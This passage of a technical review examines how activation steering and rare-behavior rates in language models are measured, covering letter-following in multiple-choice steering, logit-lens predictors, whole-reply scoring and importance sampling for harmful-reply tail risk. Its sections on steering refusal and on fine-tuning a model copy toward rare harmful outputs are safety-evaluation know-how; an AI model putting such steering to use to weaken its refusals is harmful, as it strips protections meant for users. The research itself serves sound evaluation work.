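| | Raj | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, with 7–8 billion parameters | Two, with 7 and 13 billion parameters |
| Open-ended prompts | 24 per behavior | 153 across the three behaviors |
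| Steering strength | Limited by accuracy on other tests | Fixed, at twice the multiple-choice strength |
| Reply limit | 2,056 tokens, then 4,096 if needed | 100 tokens |
| Judges | One model, no human check | Three models, checked against people |

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Llama 2 7B Chat is the only model that wrote open-ended replies in both, and Gao and colleagues found no clear rise in hallucination for it either. They found the clear rise in the 13-billion-parameter model, and Raj tested no model of that size.

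Steering strength and reply length could also matter. Gao and colleagues steered the open-ended replies twice as strongly as the multiple-choice answers, with no limit on how much accuracy could drop. Their judges saw at most 100 tokens of each reply. If steering mainly affects how a reply begins, its effect will look larger in a short excerpt than in a complete answer. Testing the same models with both sets of strengths and length limits would show which difference matters.

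### Steering toward a letter instead of a meaning

A gain in multiple-choice scores can be misleading if the steering direction favors a particular letter regardless of its meaning. Gao and colleagues tested this with NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behavior is taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They computed CAA directions from prompts in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then kept the directions fixed and changed what the letters meant.

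The direction from "taboo" to "expected" was also the direction from the letter A to the letter C. In a test where A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal", steering should raise A relative to B if the direction captures the meaning. If it captures the letters, steering should raise C relative to A, favoring "normal" over "expected".

The table shows the average shifts in the difference between two letters' log-probabilities in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted the effect of random directions of the same length.

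| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift toward the original letter | Shift toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original letters, the two explanations predict the same result, so the shift of 4.63 can't distinguish them. Across the other five arrangements, the average shift was 3.4 toward the original letter but only 0.3 toward the intended meaning. In two of the five, steering moved the model away from the intended answer.

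A was always in the first row, so its position on the page could have caused this. To check, the researchers varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect followed a label's place in its series more than its row, so a direction toward C also favored Z and 3. But the effect was much weaker with the new labels. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

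Most of the letter effect came from a small part of the steering direction. Gao and colleagues calculated which activation changes most affect the logit differences between letters, and used these changes to split each direction into two parts. The part that affects the letters made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of its letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. A direction built only from these activation changes, with no contrast between taboo and expected behavior, had almost twice the letter effect of the CAA direction. An intervention can therefore get a very high letter score without containing any information about the behavior.

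### Where meaning won

In tests with all three sets of labels, Qwen2.5-7B shifted more toward the intended meaning (2.20) than toward the original letter's place in the series (1.55). It also shifted more toward the meaning in all five rearrangements of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other three models shifted more toward the letter on MNLI.

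On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, OK or good, the four models on average shifted more toward the intended meaning than toward the original letter in all five rearrangements. The shifts were 7 to 20 percentage points toward the meaning and −2 to 10 points toward the letter.

Some of this difference may come from the layers steered rather than the task. Gao and colleagues steered about three quarters of the way through each model's layers for NormBank and MNLI, but used earlier layers for Social Chemistry 101 in three of the four models. When they varied the layer on NormBank, meaning had a slight advantage halfway through the model, while the letter had a clear advantage at three quarters.

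The letter effect remained when the researchers kept only NormBank items that the unsteered model answered correctly under all six arrangements, so confusion about the new letter meanings doesn't explain it.

As a remedy, the researchers also averaged directions computed under all six arrangements, so that no letter always had the same meaning. This reduced the letter's advantage over meaning in every model. The score fell from 4.62 to 1.26 with the original letters but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer with the words themselves. A researcher who chose between the original and averaged directions by their scores with the original letters would have picked the one with less influence on the written labels.

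Letter-following probably doesn't explain the refusal result in Llama 2, though. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the tests of the published hallucination and refusal directions, the effect toward the intended answer was 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before. So both directions followed the content of the answers, yet the refusal direction still didn't increase refusal in open-ended replies.

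One remaining possibility is that recognizing a refusal and writing one depend on different parts of the model's computation. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt already contains a written refusal and the model only has to choose it. An open-ended reply is likely to start with different tokens, such as "I" or "Here", and later tokens also affect whether it becomes a refusal. Neither study tracked those tokens. Tracking them with and without steering would show whether the effect disappears at the first token or later in the reply.

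### Predicting which concepts can be steered

The best evidence for token measures comes from research on where steering works. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to get next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped at that layer. For each concept, Billa measured how often the correct answer had the highest probability at each layer, then used the best layer's accuracy to predict how well steering would work.

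The main test used up to 24 pairs of one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", in five models. Ranking the concepts by the logit lens's accuracy and by the largest steering effect gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, the lens was right 41% of the time for continents, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 20 percentage points. For "ancient" and "modern", the lens was never right and steering had no effect.

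The outcome here was the change in a single next token's probability. The logit lens and the steering effect both depend on the same output step, so they should correlate to some extent. If applying the output step directly to a direction increases a token's logit, adding that direction near the end of the model will usually increase the token's probability.

The logit lens was still useful for choosing where to steer. Billa also trained simple classifiers to separate the target answer from the others using the activations. The classifiers were over 93% accurate at every layer, but their accuracy didn't show where steering would work. For sequences such as the months, steering at the classifier's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, while steering at the layer chosen by the logit lens raised it by 35 points. So a concept can be easy to detect at a layer where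 steering has little effect on the next token.

Some of the correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens couldn't read and steering couldn't change. When Billa kept only concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Across a more varied set of concepts, with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal differ from one another at least as much as those concepts do.

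Billa also showed some longer completions. In one experiment, steering toward "Paris" changed Gemma's completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, changed nothing. The examples show that the rest of a sentence can follow from the changed token, but they don't measure how often this happens. Billa says the main task for future work is to test longer outputs systematically.

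### Predictors of success in longer replies

Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about whether a different measurement could predict how well steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied CAA on 36 two-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when a behavior's positive and negative examples lay further apart along the steering direction, and when the individual differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

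Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including double spacing, personality traits and imitations of public figures, and used a judge model to score whole replies. The separation between the positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average judged score, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The predictor may have failed because the test changed from two-choice questions to open-ended replies, but the studies also used different models, behaviors and measures of separation. Bas and Novak describe theirs inconsistently, sometimes as a difference in activations and sometimes in judged scores. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a predictor validated on answer letters will work for long replies.

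Their experiments also show that a longer reply can display the intended trait and still fail. As steering strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while the relevance and coherence of the replies fell steadily. Across all trials, steered replies averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 79 to 82 when the researchers described the desired behavior in the prompt. A score based on two answer letters misses this loss of relevance and coherence because the model doesn't have to write anything else.

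### Scoring a whole reply by its probability

Researchers can keep some of the convenience of token measures while taking more of the reply into account. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, did this to decide which attention heads to steer. (Attention heads are the separate units in a layer that pass information between positions.)

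The method starts with two similar prompts, such as one that asks for an explanation of time in prose and one that asks for it in verse. The model writes a reply to each. The researchers then run the prose prompt again while replacing one head's output with its output from the verse prompt. The head's score is

log P(verse reply | prose prompt, changed head) − log P(prose reply | prose prompt, changed head).

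Each log-probability is a sum over all the tokens of a reply, so the score can detect an effect that is too spread out for a first-token measure. If changing a head multiplies the probability of each of 100 tokens in the verse reply by 1.03, the first token's probability hardly changes, but the whole reply becomes about 19 times as likely. The score is also differentiable, so attribution patching can estimate every head's effect on it at once.

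This score is closely related to the earlier formula for small interventions, in which the slope of a behavior's log-odds is the difference between two averages. Both compare how an intervention changes the log-probability of replies with and without the behavior. But the formula requires replies sampled in response to the original prompt, and these verse replies came from a prompt that asked for verse. They may be quite different from the verse a model would occasionally write when asked for prose.

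Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the method on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. They selected heads, steered them and had a judge model grade the resulting replies. A reply counted as a success only if it got the highest mark for the intended behavior, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all tasks, models and steering settings, the success rate was 40% for heads chosen by the whole-reply score, 34% for heads chosen by trained classifiers and 27% for randomly chosen heads.

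This is good evidence that the whole-reply score helps in choosing where to steer. But the experiment didn't include heads chosen by their effect on the first token, so it doesn't show that scoring the whole reply works better than scoring one token. How the heads were chosen also mattered less for some behaviors. Steering a random 3% of heads succeeded every time in making one model's feedback less sycophantic on the prompts used for development.

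Success rates on new datasets ranged across models from about 10% to 30% for reducing sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse. Even a score that covers every token of an example reply therefore can't replace checking what the model writes on new prompts.

### A model of examples and steering

In-context learning raises the same question, because researchers usually measure the effect of examples in a prompt on a short answer. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues, mentioned earlier, adds the effects of examples and steering on the log-odds of a persona-matching answer. In full, for N examples and steering strength m, it is

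log-odds = b + a·m + γNᶜ.

Here b is the log-odds without examples or steering. The values of a and γ determine how much steering and examples matter. The exponent c is between 0 and 1, so each example has less effect than the one before.

The equation comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given evidence. The log-odds of a hypothesis given the evidence are its log-odds beforehand plus a term for how strongly the evidence favors it. In this interpretation, the hypothesis is that the persona is the right one to adopt. The examples are evidence for it, and steering changes how likely the hypothesis is before the model sees any examples. Bigelow and colleagues therefore call the log-odds the model's "belief" in the persona.

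Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and c = 0.5. Without steering, the probability reaches 0.5 (log-odds of 0) after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the required number to 16. With 16 examples, steering raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.50. With no examples, the same steering raises it only from 0.002 to 0.018.

The tests used 1,000 questions for each of five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. Each question gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so steering that only favored "Yes" would gain nothing on average. This balance avoids the main problem that Gao and colleagues found in their letter-based directions.

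The correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities was measured at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting the equation. They fitted it separately to each persona's average results and tested it on the same personas. Because the probabilities ranged from near 0 to near 1, any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would also have a high correlation. Predicting how many examples it takes to reach a probability of 0.5 at each strength is a harder test, and the correlation between predicted and observed numbers was 0.97.

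The equation also described a task in which a model had to learn deliberately mixed-up sentiment labels for sentences. But even for one-token answers, steering stopped having a predictable effect when it was very strong, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### From a Yes or No to a whole reply

If the rest of a reply merely carries out the "Yes" or "No", the same S-shaped curve should describe the behavior rate, stretched between two constants. With q₁ and q₀ as the continuation rates after the persona-matching answer and after the other answer,

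behavior rate = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) σ(b + a·m + γNᶜ).

This works only if q₁ and q₀ don't depend on N or m, but examples in the prompt and ongoing steering generally change these continuation rates. A model could then output "Yes" more often and also show the behavior more often after "Yes", which would make the behavior rate rise faster than the equation predicts.

A behavior can also become common at a very different point from where a single token becomes likely. Suppose the equation gives the log-odds of a swear word at each position, with b = −10, γ = 1 and c = 0.5. A swear word then reaches a probability of 0.5 at any one position after 100 examples. But if the positions are independent, a 500-token reply has an even chance of containing a swear word when the probability at each position is only 0.14%, which takes just 12 examples. A behavior that requires many tokens in a row to go a certain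 way would instead become common later than any one of those tokens becomes likely.

The additive model could still hold for whole replies. A researcher could test it by sampling open-ended replies at several steering strengths and numbers of examples, having a judge label them, and fitting the equation to the log-odds of the behavior rate. If the effects of steering and examples add up, plotting the log-odds against Nᶜ should give parallel lines for the different steering strengths. The "Yes" and "No" results make this a reasonable hypothesis, but the values of b, a, γ and c would have to be estimated from the open-ended replies.

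### Task vectors and function vectors

Other researchers extract what a model has learned from examples and apply it to a prompt that has none. To make a task vector, they give the model a few worked examples, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by an unfinished one. They save one layer's activation at the last arrow. Then they run the model on a new prompt, such as "fast →", and replace the activation at its arrow with the saved one. If the model answers "slow", the saved activation contained enough information to identify the task.

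A function vector is the sum of a small set of attention heads' average outputs over many prompts whose examples show a task. To choose the heads, researchers scramble the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task, then restore one head's usual output at a time. They keep the heads that most increase the probability of the correct next token. They then add the function vector to the activations at the end of a new prompt.

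The usual score for both methods is how often the correct next token becomes the most probable one. This measures nearly the whole task when the answer is a one-word antonym, but much less of it when the answer is a translated sentence. A task vector changes the activations at one position, and the model then has to continue the task without further intervention. When Ruscio and Thompson edited models to start factual answers correctly, most of the complete answers were still wrong, even though each was only a short name. A task vector could do better because it also changes the information stored for later tokens, but a next-token score doesn't measure whether it does.

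Some evidence suggests that success on such tasks doesn't carry over to broader behavior. Bas and Novak cite a 2024 comparison by Brumley and colleagues in which function vectors did better on tasks that require precision, while another method based on in-context examples was better at shifting behavior. Bigelow and colleagues also unexpectedly found that steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples had less effect than vectors of the same length computed from a single question.

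A fairer test of a task vector would use answers of different lengths. For translation, a researcher could insert the vector once, let the model write complete translations of words, phrases and sentences, and record the share correct at each length. Repeating the test with only the first token inserted would show how much of any success depends on the vector's effect on later tokens.

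## How can the behavior rate itself be estimated?

Counting the replies judged to show a behavior works well when the behavior is common, but a rare one can take millions of replies to measure, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer.

### How many replies are enough?

If k of n independent replies to a prompt show the behavior, the estimated rate is k/n. Its standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n), where R is the true rate. At R = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 replies and 2.5 with 400.

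Comparing an intervention with no intervention requires two estimates, each with its own error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from R to R′ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [R(1 − R) + R′(1 − R′)] / (R′ − R)²

replies:

| Change in rate | Replies per condition |
|---|---|
| 22% → 56% | 30 |
| 50% → 60% | 380 |
| 10% → 15% | 680 |
| 1% → 2% | 2,300 |
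| 0.1% → 0.2% | 23,500 |

For rare behaviors, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of cases found. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) required at least 500 cases, which keeps this error below 5%. For a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 replies, that takes about 50 million replies. They sampled that many for each of 20 prompts, using a model with only 0.8 billion parameters and replies of at most 50 tokens.

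Finding no cases doesn't mean that the rate is zero. A behavior with rate R stays absent from n replies with probability (1 − R)^n, which falls to 5% when R is about 3/n. After 300 replies without a case, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. (Two-sided intervals give about 3.7/n, because they allow for only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

### Errors from prompts and judges

More replies to the same prompts don't make those prompts more representative. Suppose a researcher samples 100 replies to each of 24 prompts, and the true rate is 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, so the average rate is 0.5. The sample average has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points as an estimate for these 24 prompts, but 8.2 points as an estimate for all prompts of the same kind.

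The difference comes from the variation among prompts. With M randomly chosen prompts and n replies to each, the variance of the average is

V/M + W/(Mn),

where V is the variance of the rates among prompts and W is the average of R(1 − R). Increasing n shrinks only the second term. One reply to each of 2,400 prompts would cost as much to sample as 100 replies to each of 24, but would have a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 8.2. For an intervention, it helps to use the same prompts in both conditions and take the difference on each. V is then the variance of the changes, which may be much smaller than the variance of the rates.

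Judge errors don't shrink with more samples of any kind. If a judge recognizes a share s of the replies that show the behavior and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured rate is

sR + f(1 − R).

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, a true rate of 0.1% looks like 1.1%. We could solve the formula for R, but the correction would be useless unless we knew f to within a small fraction of 0.1%. For two behaviors that needed a language model as judge, Xun and colleagues had a second model review every reply the first had flagged, and counted only the replies that both flagged. This reduces false alarms with little extra computation, since few replies need the second check, but it can also lower s.

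If an intervention doesn't change s and f, the measured change in the rate is (s − f) times the true change. But an intervention that makes replies less coherent could change s and f, and the measured rate could then change even if R didn't.

### Ten thousand replies per query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a small sample can miss. They gave five chat models 313 harmful queries and judged one greedy reply to each query, then 10,000 replies to each sampled at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the queries, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase could come from the switch from greedy decoding to sampling rather than from the number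 of replies.

The 74.0% is a share of queries and not a behavior rate. If query i has a harmful-reply rate of Rᵢ, the expected share is the average over queries of

1 − (1 − Rᵢ)^10,000.

A query with a rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and a query with a rate of one in 1,000 is almost certain to be counted. So if 74% of queries are counted, the average rate per reply could be anywhere from about 0.013%, if all queries had the same rate, to 74%, if the model always answered the counted queries harmfully and never the rest.

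Which of two models appears more harmful can also depend on how many replies are sampled per query. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when few replies were sampled, but to more queries after 1,000 samples per query. With one reply per query, the expected share of queries that get a harmful reply equals the average rate of harmful replies. A model can therefore have a lower average rate but give harmful replies to more of the queries when each is sampled many times.

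Counting queries with at least one harmful reply makes the result very sensitive to judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of completely safe queries would be counted. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate on its replies was below about one in 50,000, assuming the rate was similar across queries. Llama's replies may have been harder to judge, though, so some of its 74% could be false alarms.

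Rates this low matter because models write so many replies. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a behavior with an average rate of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws replies from a distribution in which the behavior is more common, then corrects for the difference. If G(y) is the probability of reply y under the new distribution, often called the proposal, we can rewrite the behavior rate as

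R = Σ P(y) J(y) = Σ G(y) w(y) J(y), with w(y) = P(y)/G(y).

So we can sample replies from G, multiply each verdict J(y) by the weight w(y), and take the average. The weight is a product of one ratio per token:

w(y) = [p(y₁)/g(y₁)] × [p(y₂ | y₁)/g(y₂ | y₁)] × …

The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if the proposal G can produce every reply that P can produce and that shows the behavior. Top-k or top-p truncation in G can violate this condition because it makes some replies impossible.

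Suppose one reply in 1,000 shows a behavior, and the proposal makes every such reply 500 times as likely. Half of the sampled replies then show the behavior, each with a weight of 0.002. With 500 samples, the estimate has a relative standard error of 4.5%. Direct sampling would need about 500,000 replies to match that.

The gain disappears if the proposal raises the probability of some forms of the behavior but not others. Suppose the behavior has two forms, each with a probability of 0.0005. The proposal raises the first to 0.5 but lowers the second to 0.00001. In 500 samples, the second form has a 0.5% chance of appearing, so the estimate is usually close to 0.0005, half the true rate. If it appears, its weight is 50 and the estimate jumps to about 0.1, 100 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, but a researcher who runs the method once will probably get an underestimate that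 looks precise.

The ideal proposal would produce only replies with the behavior, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal R and the estimate would have no error, but building this proposal exactly requires knowing R.

### Reusing replies to test an intervention

The same method can estimate the behavior rate under an intervention from replies sampled without it. The unmodified model is the proposal, and each reply's weight is its probability with the intervention divided by its probability without it.

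In the earlier example with "can't", the intervention raised the probability of "I" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the probability of "can't" after "I" from 0.9 to 0.5. A reply that opens with "I can't" therefore gets a weight of (0.6/0.2) × (0.5/0.9) = 1.67, and one that opens with "Here" gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Before the intervention, 18% of replies were refusals that opened with "I can't" and 4% were refusals that opened with "Here". The new refusal rate is 0.18 × 1.67 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.32, which matches the exact calculation.

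Reweighting saves a lot of work because the modified model only has to compute the probabilities of existing replies, not write new ones, and the judge's verdicts still apply. The calculation must use the same decoding settings as normal use and apply the intervention at the same positions. It also needs enough original replies that show the behavior. If there are none, the estimate is zero whatever the intervention does.

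Long replies are a bigger problem, because each token adds another factor to the weight. Suppose that at every position the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the sampled token has a variance of c around its mean of 1. Then n weighted replies of T tokens are worth only about n/(1 + c)^T ordinary ones, a number called the effective sample size. With c = 0.01, the ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, and 10,000 replies are worth:

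| Reply length in tokens | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8,200 |
| 200 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 70 |
| 1,000 | less than 1 |

Reweighting is therefore practical for short replies and weak interventions, but not for strong steering over hundreds of tokens. Researchers usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights they observe. That estimate can be too high when the replies with the largest weights were never sampled, as in the example with two forms of a behavior.

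### How accurate are the estimates?

Angell and colleagues used steered versions of each model as proposals and had two ways to keep the weights stable. They could mix the steered model's probabilities with the original model's at each token. They could also switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens, so that all later ratios equal 1. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries and used those settings for the rest.

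Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Computation falls by less, because sampling from a mixture means running two models. For sycophancy and hallucination, tested on 20 queries each, the method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behavior was rare.

This evidence is weaker for the rarest behaviors. Ten cases in 10,000 replies give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, so even the reference values are imprecise. The comparison also left out queries for which direct sampling found no cases. Some reported rates are as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 direct samples can't confirm.

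The estimates do show how much the rate depends on a query's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the queries 25 times each. In one case, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million for the original query and 19% for the paraphrase with the highest estimate. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps. Still, when the researchers directly sampled replies to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful replies appeared sooner. A precise rate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate when another user asks the same thing in different words.

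Xun and colleagues tested importance sampling on 21 combinations of prompt and behavior, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, whose rates they knew from their 50 million replies. With 960 samples each, estimates from proposals based on well-chosen system prompts were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. The best proposals came from fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behavior, but their estimates were still wrong by a factor of about four, and building these proposals took millions of model runs. Most of the poor estimates were too low.

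Steering raised the behavior to at least 10% of replies in only 12 of the 21 combinations. It always worked for swearing and never for mentions of goblins. The good results of Angell and colleagues may therefore depend partly on their choice of behaviors that steering can easily produce.

Better proposals can save much more computation. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model to show the behavior more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For events rarer than one in 10 million, such as a certain token appearing in the text, this method took on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish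 one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect an intervention that doubles the rate.

### Sampling only from the original model

Liu and colleagues estimate the rate without a proposal. Their method starts many replies with equal weights and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the behavior. It copies replies in groups that have few, deletes some in groups that have many, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, but it is more precise when the replies in each group have similar continuation rates.

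The gains so far are modest. For toxic stories with a rate of about one in 80,000, the best grouping needed roughly half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone needed more than twice as many.

The same paper tested the estimator of Angell and colleagues on three categories of harmful query, with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, its estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for the new method. This may not be a fair test of importance sampling. In one category, the steered proposal produced harmful replies in only 1.9% of samples, half as often as the original model, when it was meant to produce them more often. For the category with the smallest errors, estimates from direct sampling of 1,024 replies would have varied about as little between runs as the new method's did.

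A clearer advantage is that the weighted replies remain usable if the definition of the behavior changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, estimates from their stored samples stayed within about 15% of the reference. The two importance-sampling methods, whose proposals were built for the old threshold, gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold.

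Dorman and colleagues repeatedly resample parts of a reply, much as Karan and Du do, but they accept or reject each change so that replies with a rare score gradually become more common among the samples. The method requires a score that changes gradually. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it never reached events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Related methods that estimate something else

Some work on rare outputs randomizes the prompt instead of the reply. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew random inputs, such as strings of code tokens, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. To get reference values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each type, which was feasible because the models had only one to four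 layers. Importance sampling over inputs was generally more accurate than extrapolating from the model's activations.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved the activation-based method by approaching the rare event in stages. The new method often did best when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do best when underestimates were penalized much more.

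These results don't transfer directly to behavior rates. Under greedy decoding, the next token depends only on the final activations for one input, whereas a sampled reply depends on many random choices. A researcher could still use reweighting, combined with a separate estimate of the behavior rate for each prompt, to get an average over a large population of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also estimates a probability over prompts. It defines increasingly severe levels of behavior and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. For example, five steps with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of one in 100,000.

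*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the rate instead of an estimate. Its method searches the tree of possible replies to a fixed prompt, starting with branches that look likely to turn harmful. When a partial reply meets the definition of harm, the method adds that partial reply's probability to a running total. The true rate is at least this total, even if the branches were poorly chosen.

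This bound applies to whole replies, but only for behaviors that later text can't undo. Using a swear word is such a behavior, but refusing isn't, because a reply can begin by refusing and then help. In most of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the guarantee covers the appearance of those words, not whether the reply was useful to someone with bad intentions.

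The bounds can also be very loose. With about 1,000 generated tokens, one test on Llama-3.2-3B gave a lower bound of about four in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no cases and gave an upper bound of about 5%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. Getting an upper bound from the tree would require exploring nearly all the likely replies, which isn't feasible when replies are long.

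*PosteriorBench* addresses the separate problem of finding realistic examples of a rare behavior. The target is the distribution of the model's replies given that they show the behavior. No method that Xun and colleagues tried both took little compute and matched that distribution closely. All of the methods did worse on two behaviors in replies of up to 2,048 tokens, partly because mismatches accumulate over a longer text. Examples can show what a failure looks like and prove that it is possible. But the share of a search method's samples that show the behavior isn't the model's behavior rate unless the researcher reweights the samples.

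### When to screen with tokens and when to sample

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate steering vectors and 100 prompts of 100 tokens each. Reading the first-token probabilities for every vector on every prompt means processing about 10 million tokens. Sampling 50 replies of 200 tokens for each of those pairs would mean generating a billion tokens and judging 5 million replies.

A researcher could also combine token scores with sampling. The first step is to sample replies for 30 randomly chosen candidates and check whether those that change the behavior rate most also have high token scores. If they do, the researcher can use token scores to narrow the full list to ten candidates, then sample replies to choose among those. This takes about 50 million tokens in total, or 5% of the number needed to sample replies for every candidate.

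In screening, it is worse for the token measure to miss a good candidate than to pick a bad one. Sampling will expose a bad pick after 5,000 replies, but nobody will look again at a good candidate that scored low. The finalists also need to be tested on fresh prompts, since the best of 1,000 scores is likely to be partly luck. The check on 30 candidates covers only that model, behavior, prompt format and type of intervention. It would have to be repeated before using the same tokens to compare steering against putting examples in the prompt, for instance.

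If the check fails, or if the result is meant to be a rate that users would see, the estimate has to come from judged replies (including those sampled by forced continuation). A relative error of 10% requires about 100 replies that show the behavior, which means sampling about 1,000 replies at a rate of 10%, 100,000 at 0.1% and 10 million at 0.001%. Direct sampling is the safest choice when that many replies are feasible. When the rate is too low for that, importance sampling is worth trying, after checking it against direct sampling on prompts where the behavior is common enough to count.

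Token measures can still help with rare behaviors. Yang and colleagues used token probabilities to guide the training of their proposal because almost none of the early samples showed the behavior, so the verdicts alone provided little training signal. The final estimate depended only on the importance weights and on whether each complete reply met the definition.
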